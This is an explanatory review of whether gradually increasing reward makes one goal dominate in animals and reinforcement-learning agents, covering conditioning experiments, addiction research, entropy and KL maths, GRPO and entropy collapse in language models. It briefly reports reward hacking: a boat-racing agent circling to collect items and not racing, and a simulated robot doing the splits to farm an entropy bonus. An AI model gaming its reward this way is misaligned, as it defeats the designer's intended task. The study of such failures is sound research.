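# Effects of Gradually Increasing Reward Magnitude on Goal Dominance in Learning Agents

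## Reward, goals and what dominance means

A learning agent is an animal, a person or a computer program that changes its behaviour based on the consequences. A reward is an outcome that makes the behaviour before it more likely, such as a food pellet, a dose of a drug, a payment or, for a program, a number. Most agents have several rewarding things to do and divide their behaviour among them. Dominance means that one activity or goal takes up most of an agent's behaviour at the expense of the others.

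One suggested route to dominance is a reward that grows. If a trainer raises the reward for one activity step by step, the suggestion goes, the agent ends up with a single overriding goal. This sounds like one claim, but it is a chain of four, and any of them could hold while the next one fails:

- As the reward rises, behaviour narrows: the agent does fewer different things.
- The rewarded activity takes time from other activities.
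- The drives behind those other activities grow weaker.
- The effect outlasts the reward, so behaviour stays lopsided after the reward has returned to its old size.

An activity that loses time to another may be either displaced or weakened. Displacement leaves the drive behind the activity intact, so the activity returns when conditions change. If the drive itself has lost strength, the activity has been weakened and does not come back. For example, a rat that presses a lever all afternoon has no time left to groom, explore or rest. If it grooms as usual once the experimenter takes the lever away, pressing had only displaced grooming. Displacement and weakening look the same while the rat is pressing, so an observer has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

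### Where the evidence comes from

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever for food, and the experimenter decides how many presses are required and how much food the rat gets for them. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats solve puzzles by trial and error and concluded that animals repeat actions with pleasant outcomes and drop those with unpleasant ones. Ivan Pavlov had meanwhile shown that animals also learn which cues signal food, and that they stop responding to a cue when the food stops coming, which is called extinction.

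Leon Kamin's later discovery of "blocking" matters more for rising rewards. Once a rat had fully learned that one cue announced an outcome, it learned nothing about a second cue that Kamin added to the first, because learning requires surprise and the outcome was no longer surprising. Later experiments restored learning about the second cue by changing the outcome, for instance by increasing its amount. A larger reward than expected can therefore prompt new learning, which is one reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

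In self-administration experiments, a rat presses a lever not for food but for a drug delivered into its blood through a catheter, or for weak electrical pulses to a part of the brain where stimulation is rewarding. Brain stimulation lets the experimenter precisely control the strength and timing of the reward under stable bodily conditions, whereas food loses value as the animal eats.

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, turns learning from reward into algorithms. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, in the form of probabilities: go left with probability 0.7, say, and right with probability 0.3. After an action the program receives a number, the reward. Its task is to maximise the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which distant rewards usually count for less:

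$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Many algorithms keep an estimate $V$ of the return to expect from each situation $S$, and correct it by the prediction error $\delta$, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

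The arrow stands for the update, and the small number $\alpha$ sets its size. Suppose a program expects 2 points from a lever and gets 4, and no further reward follows. The error is 2, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from 2 to 2.2. After many repetitions the estimate settles near 4, the error vanishes, and learning stops until the reward changes. These algorithms resemble Kamin's rats because they grew out of models of animal learning. They also fit a good deal of brain activity. In the classic recordings from monkeys, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired roughly in line with a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa also list findings that do not fit, so the parallel between animals and algorithms is only a guide.

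Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. They compare an action's result with a baseline, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the action becomes more or less probable and by how much. Developers train language models this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is the policy, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. The reward may come from a model that has learned human preferences, from another language model acting as judge, or from an automatic checker. With a checker, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, which *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes as now the standard method. In the variant that *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) sets out, the model writes several answers to the same problem,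 and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below, and the update makes the right ones more probable. Dividing by the spread strongly affects whether the size of a reward matters at all.

### What counts as a larger reward

Reward magnitude is the size of a single reward, such as the number of pellets, the dose, the strength of the stimulation, or the number a program receives. People often say "bigger reward" when they mean something else, and these other things do not all have the same effects.

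More reward may mean more frequent reward. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) rewarded students for clicking a button, then replaced the mouse with a stiff spring that took about seventy times the force. Each reward was ten or twenty times as large when the button was one colour as when it was the other (or, for some students, three snacks instead of one), but the larger rewards did not make clicking more resistant to the extra effort. When some of the same students worked for equal rewards that came ten times as often under one colour, clicking was generally more resistant under that colour. With seven participants, the experiments cannot establish that magnitude never matters, and earlier work with pigeons suggests that it does. But they do show that evidence about frequent rewards does not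 automatically apply to large ones.

A change in the probability of a reward is just as easy to mistake for a change in its size. Breton, Conover and Shizgal (2014), in *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking*, had rats hold down a lever for a set total time to earn brain stimulation. When only half of the completed holds earned stimulation, the rats behaved as though the required time had roughly doubled, and hardly at all as though the stimulation had become weaker. Time spent at the lever, measured at only one required time and one stimulation strength, would not have shown whether the reward was unreliable or weak.

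Delay can be confused with reward magnitude because both change how much a reward adds to the return. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps late adds only 0.37 to the return. Moving it to the next step has the same effect on the return as making it 2.7 times as large without moving it. Language models are mostly an exception because, as Yang and colleagues note, nearly all of their training sets the discount factor to 1, so delay doesn't reduce what a reward adds to the return.

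The amount of training is the hardest factor to separate from a *gradual* increase, because a reward that rises over ten weeks comes with ten weeks of practice. An agent might form a fixed habit in that time even if the reward never changed. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a tone announced sugar water. Mice needed about 94 pairings to learn this when trials were a minute apart, but only about 9 when they were ten minutes apart, so both groups took the same total time. An experimenter who wants to hold training constant therefore has to decide whether to match the number of rewards or the total training time.

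Imposed increases in reward can be confused with escalation of intake, which affects how far addiction research bears on the hypothesis. In an imposed increase, an experimenter or trainer raises the reward magnitude. In escalation, the animal takes more of a reward whose unit size stays the same, so the growth is a result rather than a treatment. The experiments that *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* reviews concern escalation. Experimenters varied the rats' daily access to cocaine, and rats with six hours of access took more from one day to the next, while rats with one hour did not. *Single-nucleus genomics in outbred rats with divergent cocaine addiction-like behaviors* used a fixed dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per infusion and measured escalation by the growing number of infusions. Citing such results as proof that rising rewards produce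 dominance would mistake an outcome for a cause.

Some experiments combine larger doses with long access. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, one group of rats received cocaine doses of 0.25 milligrams in the first of each day's six hours of access and 0.75 milligrams in the remaining five. The stated purpose was to speed up escalation. If those rats took more cocaine as the days went by, both the larger dose and the long access contributed.

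Dominance can also arise without any increase in reward magnitude. Yang and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which a program earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It abandoned the race and circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly. This is a standard example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through behaviour the designer did not want, and a badly chosen reward was enough to cause it. The usual reward for language models does not grow either. A correct answer earns 1 throughout training, and developers who combine several rewards typically give each a fixed weight, so a trainer would have to introduce an increase deliberately.

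### Four measures of dominance

Researchers have looked for dominance in at least four ways. Low variety is the simplest. For a program there is an exact measure, the policy entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. The entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and zero when the agent always takes the same action. For an animal, an experimenter can count the different sequences of presses it makes.

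Another measure of dominance is the share of time a goal takes up. Breton and colleagues recorded the proportion of a trial that the rat spent working for stimulation rather than resting, grooming, exploring or doing anything else in the box. Early studies of brain stimulation instead measured the speed of responding. Speed has a ceiling, as *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* points out, and many things besides the reward affect it. In *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, rats that earned three pellets at a time were willing to do more work for food, but their estimated peak rate of responding was no higher.

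Dominance can also be measured by how well a behavior persists when it takes more effort or is punished. One such test is the progressive ratio, in which each reward requires more responses than the last, and the point at which the animal gives up is its breakpoint. Larger rewards raised the breakpoint of those rats, whereas larger payments did not make the students' clicking more resistant to a stiffer button. The experiments differed in species and reward, but also in how responses earned rewards. The students' payments became available at unpredictable intervals, so slower clicking cost them little, whereas a rat on a progressive ratio gets nothing if it stops responding.

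Punishment is a harsher test of dominance, but it is misleading if the agent has not understood what causes the punishment. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained 48 rats to press two levers for food, then made one lever occasionally deliver shocks as well. About two thirds of the rats largely failed to avoid that lever. Before the shocks began, these rats had pressed no faster for food than the others, and they feared a cue that announced a shock just as much. Apparently, they had not connected the shocks with their own pressing. Similarly, in *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, some participants kept choosing a punished action until the experimenters explained what caused the punishment. Others continued even after the explanation, and only their behaviour looks like dominance.

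The remaining measure is persistence after the reward falls. It comes closest to what people fear about an agent dominated by one goal, although an agent can also persist out of habit.

Studies differ on whether these measures agree. In *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors*, de Guglielmo, Carrette and colleagues (2024) found that escalation of intake, breakpoint and use despite shocks were correlated closely enough to count as one underlying trait among more than 500 rats with long daily access to cocaine. They also cite smaller studies in which use despite punishment was unrelated to drug taking, and in the food experiment with two levers it was unrelated to reward seeking. Different ways of counting may explain part of the disagreement. The cocaine study counted infusions under shock, so a rat with a very high intake could still score high after the shocks had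 cut that intake by half. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues mainly measured each rat's drop from its own earlier rate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even the raw rate of punished pressing in their rats was only weakly related to earlier pressing.

The measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A program runs a simulated farm and has 100 steps each day. At first it divides them evenly among five jobs: picking apples, fetching water, mending fences, feeding hens and scouting the land. Over several weeks its trainer raises the reward for an apple from 1 point to 10. By the end, the program spends 80 steps a day on apples and 5 on each of the other jobs.

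Apple picking clearly dominates by share of time. Whether it dominates by variety depends on what is counted. The entropy across the five jobs has dropped from 2.32 bits to 1.12, but the program still reaches the trees by dozens of different routes. When the trainer then charges 9 points per apple, the program soon goes back to 20 steps for each job, so it is sensitive to cost. The same happens when the trainer drops the charge and returns the reward to 1 point, so the dominance does not persist. Apple picking displaced the work on the fences and the hens without weakening whatever drove the program to do that work.

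Suppose the trainer keeps the reward at 10 points for longer, until the program picks apples on all 100 steps. If the program learns only from jobs it tries, it then gets no new evidence about fences or hens, and it may keep picking apples long after the reward returns to 1 point. Measured by persistence, this is severe dominance, but it results from a lack of exploration and doesn't require an unusually strong preference for apples.

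A proper test of the whole chain would need several groups of agents: one with a small reward throughout, one with a large reward throughout, one whose reward jumps from small to large, and one whose reward rises gradually from small to large. The experimenter would hold rate, probability, delay and training equal across groups, apply all four measures, then lower the reward again and see which activities returned. Few studies come close to this design. Conditioning experiments tend to compare fixed reward sizes, most studies of escalation keep the dose constant, and language model training usually gives the same reward for a correct answer throughout. The evidence for and against the hypothesis must therefore come from studies that each test one or two of its links.

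## What a larger reward changes inside a learning algorithm

Whether a larger reward narrows behaviour is easiest to check in a learning algorithm, because the reward's effect often follows from the mathematics, without an experiment. That effect depends on whether all rewards grow or only one does, and on what else the developer has built into training.

### Multiplying every reward by the same number

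If a trainer multiplies every reward in a task by 10, every return also becomes ten times as large, so the policy with the highest expected return stays the same. The overall scale of the rewards therefore does not change which policy is best for an agent that only maximises return.

An agent can behave narrowly even when its rewards are small. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that a finite task has an optimal policy with no randomness. If one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.8, the best policy takes the better one every time, and the same is true if they are worth 0.010 and 0.008.

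Adding a constant to every reward has a different effect, at least during learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) shifted all the rewards of an agent that learns value estimates, and the agent explored more. One possible reason is that the estimates start near zero, so lowering every reward makes the actions already tried look worse than the untried ones.

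### When training also favours variety

Many developers reward or protect variety directly. An entropy bonus pays the agent for keeping its policy spread out. A KL penalty charges it for moving away from a reference policy, which in language-model training is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.) For a single decision, the agent then maximises

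$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is no longer all-or-nothing:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus. The rewards enter the formula only as $r/\beta$, so multiplying them all by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Researchers call $\beta$ a temperature, by analogy with physics, and reward scale acts as an inverse temperature. In *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018) use this equivalence to drop the temperature from their equations. They also note that the objective becomes the ordinary one as the temperature goes to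 zero.

Suppose two actions are equally likely under the reference policy and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, with $\beta = 1$. The best policy takes the better action 55 per cent of the time. Multiplying both rewards by 10 raises this to 88 per cent, and multiplying them by 50 raises it to 99.995 per cent, although the ratio between the rewards stays the same. In this setting, larger rewards narrow the optimal policy itself, not just the agent's behaviour during training.

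However, this only works while the weight stays fixed. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) explain in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* that a fixed weight is hard to choose without knowing the scale of the rewards. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for controlling robots, therefore adjusts the weight during training until the entropy meets a target. If all rewards grow fifty-fold, so does the weight, and the behaviour stays as varied as before.

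In one experiment from the same study, the entropy bonus outweighed the penalty for delay. An agent had to walk along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 reward for every step until it reached the end. With a fixed entropy weight of 0.2, acting at random earned it a bonus of about 0.14 per step. It could therefore collect more by never finishing, and it rarely reached the end. A penalty of 0.5 per step would have outweighed the bonus.

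A simulated two-legged robot learned to collect the bonus for longer by doing the splits and staying in place, which lengthened each episode. The bonus faded at about 1.2 million training steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million and took quite some time to unlearn the behaviour.

### Reward size as step size

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, change the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

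$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ the advantage. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the baseline by 10 as well, and so also the advantage. The update is then as large as if the developer had raised the learning rate tenfold.

For the two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, starting from equal probabilities, the baseline is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. With a learning rate of 1, an average update raises the probability of the better action from 50 to 52.5 per cent. With rewards ten times as large, the same update raises it to 73 per cent. Without a bonus or penalty, both agents move towards the same policy, but the one with larger rewards gets there faster. In practice, an agent that takes large steps can settle on an action that happened to do well early on, before it has properly tried the others.

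Much of modern training cancels this effect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method for language models, cancels it most completely because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If two answers out of eight are right and each earns 1, a right answer has a standardised advantage of 1.73. If each earns 100 instead, the average is 25, the spread is 43.3, and the standardised advantage is still 1.73. Developers usually apply the KL penalty as a separate term after this division, so the inverse-temperature effect disappears as well. Petrenko and colleagues also tested RLOO and LOOP, two close relatives of GRPO that subtract an average but don't divide by the spread, so a larger reward still produces a larger advantage.

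The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, may still cancel the effect of larger rewards on update size. Adam, the most common kind, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If rewards are ten times as large from the start, the average is too, and the factor cancels. A sudden increase makes updates larger for a while because the average still reflects the old gradients. With Adam's usual settings and otherwise steady gradients, a tenfold jump makes updates up to about five times as large. A tenfold rise spread over 10,000 updates, by the same small percentage each time, makes them only about a fifth larger. These figures come from calculation rather than experiment, but they suggest that a gradual increase disturbs the step size less than a sudden one. Adam rescales the reward and the penalty together, so it doesn't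 cancel the inverse-temperature effect.

Clipping also limits the step. In each round of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), on which GRPO builds, the agent collects a batch of attempts and makes several updates from it. PPO compares each sampled action's new probability with its old one and stops pushing it further once the ratio leaves a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Larger rewards then mostly bring the policy to the edge of the band sooner. Petrenko and colleagues proved that the band also limits the change in entropy, so that at least 80 per cent of it remains after one round. But the limit applies to each round separately, and twenty rounds at the maximum loss would leave about 1 per cent of the original entropy.

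DeepMind's early agents for Atari video games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. A later method called PopArt rescaled the agent's value estimates as the rewards changed.

### Raising only one reward

In the hypothesis, the reward for one activity grows while the rewards for the others stay the same. This changes the ratio between the rewards, so rescaling them all by the same factor cannot cancel the effect.

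Take two actions again, equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 0.1$. One is worth 1.0 throughout. The trainer raises the reward for the other from 0.5 to 1.5:

| Reward for the raised action | Its share of choices | Policy entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 73% | 0.84 |
| 1.2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 0.06 |

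The action's share of choices rises from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, and almost half of that rise happens as the reward goes from 0.9 to 1.1. A steadily rising reward can therefore produce a fairly abrupt change in behaviour, which an observer might mistake for the start of a new process.

If the action whose reward is rising starts out as the less likely of the two, behaviour also becomes more varied before it narrows. The larger reward first brings the two actions' probabilities closer together, and behaviour narrows only once that action becomes the more likely one.

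The best policy at 1.5 is the same whether the trainer got there in one jump or in a thousand small steps. Any special effect of a gradual increase in an algorithm like this must therefore come from the path that learning takes.

Even when rewards are standardised within a group, a larger reward for one approach can make a rival approach less likely. Suppose four answers to a problem earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, so that their standardised advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the trainer raises the reward for the fourth answer's approach to 10, the advantages become −0.65, −0.65, −0.42 and +1.72. The third answer still earns 1, but training now makes it less likely. Raising the reward further has little effect, since no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73.

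### How narrowing feeds itself

Policy-gradient training is usually on-policy, meaning that the agent learns from actions its current policy has just produced. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the practical problems of such training, describes the resulting feedback loop. Reinforcing successful attempts concentrates the policy on them, so it explores less and finds fewer new successes. Training then reinforces an even smaller set of behaviours, and eventually the policy stops learning.

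In the earlier example, the agent takes its favoured action 99.995 per cent of the time, and the other action about once in 22,000 tries. If it produces answers in groups of eight, only about one group in 2,750 contains the alternative. In every other group, the answers are alike and earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

This makes narrowing hard to undo. Suppose the trainer cuts the reward for the favoured action to zero and leaves the other at 0.8. With plain policy-gradient updates and no entropy bonus or KL penalty, the policy starts to move back about 5,500 times more slowly than it would from an even split. That delay could keep the farm program picking apples after their reward had fallen.

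Reinforcement does not always narrow a policy, however. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cui, Zhang and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the change in entropy $H$ after one update in a given situation:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when actions that are already likely under the policy tend to score above the baseline. Rewarding a common action lowers the entropy and rewarding a rare one raises it, as in the first rows of the table. The formula also shows that if larger rewards double every advantage, entropy changes twice as fast in the same direction.

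### Entropy collapse in language models

Language models start reinforcement learning already strongly favouring some outputs, and those outputs are often right. The covariance therefore tends to be positive, and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with automatically checked answers. Without measures to prevent it, entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero. This loss of variety is called entropy collapse. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in test performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and more than 90 per cent of both came in the first 800.

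Across these runs a simple curve linked test performance $R$ to entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. The term $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so performance rises linearly as that number falls towards one. At zero entropy, performance is at most $b - a$. From the first 36 training steps of one model family, Cui and colleagues predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms that calculate advantages differently all followed the same curve. The models appeared to gain performance by losing variety in their outputs, and to stop improving once that variety was gone.

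Later experiments weaken that reading. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy fluctuated around that level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and eventually passed that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Entropy was also a poor guide to performance on most of their tests. Cui and colleagues had warned that their curve might not be universal.

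*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), the most recent comparison, distinguishes entropy from performance even more clearly. Yu, Li and Wu trained models of two sizes with six methods, one run each. The ranking by accuracy didn't match the ranking by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems.

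Part of the explanation is that a single entropy figure mixes several kinds of variety. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes loses entropy without losing anything useful. But the trained models also lost some useful variety, using a smaller range of correct solution strategies than the original model wherever the researchers could measure it.

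Such a loss may not show in the usual accuracy score. A common test for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) note in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that when $k$ is large, models often do worse after reinforcement learning than before it. A trained model is more likely to be right on its first attempt, but if that attempt fails, later ones will probably be similar.

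### Does reward size or more training drive the collapse?

None of these experiments raised the reward for a right answer, and GRPO would have cancelled any change in it. Entropy collapse therefore shows that a constant reward can narrow a policy, but it's weak evidence for the effect of a growing reward.

Entropy can fall even when the reward carries no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, gave models random rewards, unrelated to the quality of their answers, and entropy fell in all three model families they tried. They traced the drop to clipping. If the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, while a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore restrains rare tokens and leaves common ones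 free to grow. The lower limit has the opposite effect on entropy because it keeps rare tokens from shrinking too fast, but at the usual settings the upper limit had the stronger effect.

This bias depends on the model already assigning high probability to particular tokens. Before training, one of the models in the study gave a single token more than 99 per cent probability in 63 per cent of the situations it met, and after 360 training steps it did so in 86 per cent. In a model with untrained weights, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

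When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. They attribute the difference to the suppression of wrong lines of reasoning.

More training speeds up entropy collapse, but only if the set-up already favours it. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch between one, two and four. Entropy fell under standard clipping and rose under a higher upper clipping limit, and more updates sped up both changes. Entropy was also lower when the training problems were less diverse. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the collapse to a particular kind of excess training, the repeated reinforcement of tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty. When the researchers left those tokens out of the updates, entropy rose during training in all three models they tested.

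Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding in a common 16-bit number format distorts the probability ratios used in clipping, in a way that holds rare tokens back. When they corrected this and switched to a more precise format, entropy rose in a run where it had previously collapsed. They suspect that some of the collapses reported in the literature were also numerical artefacts.

Continued training on a constant reward can cause collapse, and clipping, data and numerical precision determine how fast it happens or whether it happens at all. Reward size should matter where nothing normalises it. Park and colleagues derived a formula for random rewards in which the change in entropy is proportional to the typical size of the advantage. None of these studies tested this prediction by varying reward magnitude while holding the number of updates fixed.

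### Remedies

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but results with it conflict. Cui and colleagues found that small weights had little effect and that a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than without the bonus. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), by contrast, reports better test results with 0.005 than with 0.001. Some sensitivity to the weight is expected, because the bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the reward signal. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, a KL penalty also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

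Making the model sample more randomly during training only postpones entropy collapse, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason. They found that sampling unusual answers was not enough if the update then discounted them. Using an extra training term, they separated which answers the model produces from how much weight each gets in the update, two things that normally go together. Entropy collapsed when the model sampled more randomly but the weights undid the change. It held steady when the model sampled normally but the weights imitated more random sampling.

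Other remedies target the tokens with the highest covariance. Cui and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of tokens had covariances far above the average. They either excluded some of these tokens from the update (Clip-Cov) or applied a KL penalty only to them (KL-Cov). With KL-Cov, average scores over seven mathematics tests rose by 2.0 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4 points for one with 32 billion.

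Training with Clip-Cov can collapse. In one run by Yu, Li and Wu, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps and never recovered. The model's answers had grown until they hit the length limit and nearly all of them failed, so in most updates the model had no difference in reward to learn from.

Changing the clipping limits adds no overhead. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5 to 58.5 per cent, while accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same. Petrenko and colleagues continuously adjust the upper limit to keep entropy near its starting level. Another of their methods, REPO, reduces the advantage of likely tokens and increases that of unlikely ones.

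Hamid and colleagues change the objective to score attempts in sets of four, multiplying each set's average reward by a measure of its diversity, so four copies of one successful solution score poorly. In simulated grid worlds, agents trained this way solved a wider range of tasks.

### Losing the ability to learn

A narrowed policy might recover if its reward later changed, provided the network can still learn. A neural network's ability to learn new things can decline after long training on changing tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. This can happen, for example, when some units no longer respond to any input.

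The closest evidence comes from Petrenko and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and AppWorld, one after the other. In AppWorld, a model operates simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO, which had removed nearly 90 per cent of the entropy during training, did poorly on the second task, while models trained with methods that preserve entropy did clearly better. The result held in both task orders and on average over three runs.

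The researchers attribute this to the collapsed models no longer being able to explore, though it resembles loss of plasticity. A model that never produces a good answer to a new problem has nothing to reinforce, even if its network could learn the answer easily. Training a collapsed model on worked solutions to the second task could distinguish the two explanations. If it learned from them as quickly as a fresh model, its network would be intact and only exploration would have failed.

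A developer can repair poor exploration from outside the network, with demonstrations or an entropy bonus, but a network that has lost its plasticity may need new units or a partial reset. A steadily growing reward could conceivably cause both problems, because it concentrates the policy and also keeps changing the target for any network that estimates values. The experiment with two tasks doesn't test this, because the reward for success stayed the same.

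## Larger rewards and less varied responding in animals

Policy entropy covers all the actions available to a program, but animal researchers usually measure variety within a single activity. A pigeon that only pecks a disc on a screen can still hit the centre or the edge, keep an even rhythm or peck in bursts, and touch the screen briefly or for longer. If there are two discs, it can also peck them in different orders. For place and timing, researchers usually use the standard deviation, which increases as the pecks scatter more widely around their average.

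For order, researchers use the U-value. It is the policy entropy of the sequences an animal produces, divided by the highest value it could have:

$$U = \frac{H}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the sequences in bits and $n$ the number of possible sequences. Four presses on two levers allow 16 sequences. A rat that uses all 16 equally often scores 1, one that uses only two equally often scores 0.25, and one that always repeats the same sequence scores 0. Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that a high score does not mean the animal is unpredictable. A rat that ran through all 16 sequences in a fixed order would also score 1.

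These measures test only a modest form of narrowing. A pigeon whose pecks land closer together has not given up any other activity.

### Low expectations and varied responses

In *Timing and the control of variation* (Gharib, Derby and Roberts, 2001), rats pressed a bar while a signal was on. On most trials, the first press after 40 seconds brought food. On the others, the signal lasted much longer and no food came. Once a press after the 40-second mark had gone unrewarded, the time the rats held the bar down varied much more.

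The rats might have been reacting to the missing food, or they might have stopped expecting any. A second experiment separated these explanations. Expected reward strongly affected how long the rats held the bar, while omitting an expected reward had little effect. Gharib and colleagues proposed a general rule that the form of a response varies more when the animal expects less reward.

*Effect of Reward Probability on Spatial and Temporal Variation* (Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell, 2010) gives a plausible reason why larger rewards should make behaviour less varied. An animal that tries a new way of pressing may miss out on the reward, and it loses less if the reward is poor. Trying new things can also lead to other food, which is worth more when the present source is running out. The argument does not establish how much less varied behaviour should become, or whether the narrowing stops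 at some point.

*Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off* (2025) reports that animals touched a screen closer to their previous touch if that touch had earned a reward, whether they were exploring the options or sticking with one. Some narrowing of responses may therefore be unrelated to the decision to explore.

Blaisdell, Stolyarova and Stahlman (2016), in *The Law of Expect or a Modified Law of Effect?*, considered a mechanism that doesn't need expectations. In their model, reward strengthens both a response and its power to suppress every other response. When the reward stops, the suppression weakens and the other responses reappear. This suppression is close to the idea of one behaviour crowding out the rest. In simulations with ten possible actions, the model explained more than the traditional theory, in which reward only strengthens the response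 before it. However, neither the model nor expectation alone explained all the findings.

### Two sizes of reward

Most tests of the rule varied how likely the reward was. Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011), in *The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay*, also varied its size. Their six pigeons pecked a coloured disc on a touchscreen, and each peck had a 20 per cent chance of ending the trial. Four colours signalled the four combinations of a 12.5 or 4.4 per cent chance of grain with 25.2 or 2.8 seconds of access to it. A fifth colour always brought 2.8 seconds of grain.

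The colours appeared in random order within each session, so the birds were equally hungry and practised for each colour. Training ran for 163 one-hour sessions, and the analysis covered the last 143.

Of the four combinations, only a small and unlikely reward led to more varied pecking. The horizontal positions of the pecks then had a standard deviation of 57.2 screen units, compared with an average of 41.2 for the other three combinations, which did not differ reliably from one another. The timing of the pecks showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.45 against 0.33 on a logarithmic scale. This means that the gaps between pecks typically ranged from about a third to nearly three times their usual length when the reward was small and unlikely, and from about half to twice their usual length otherwise.

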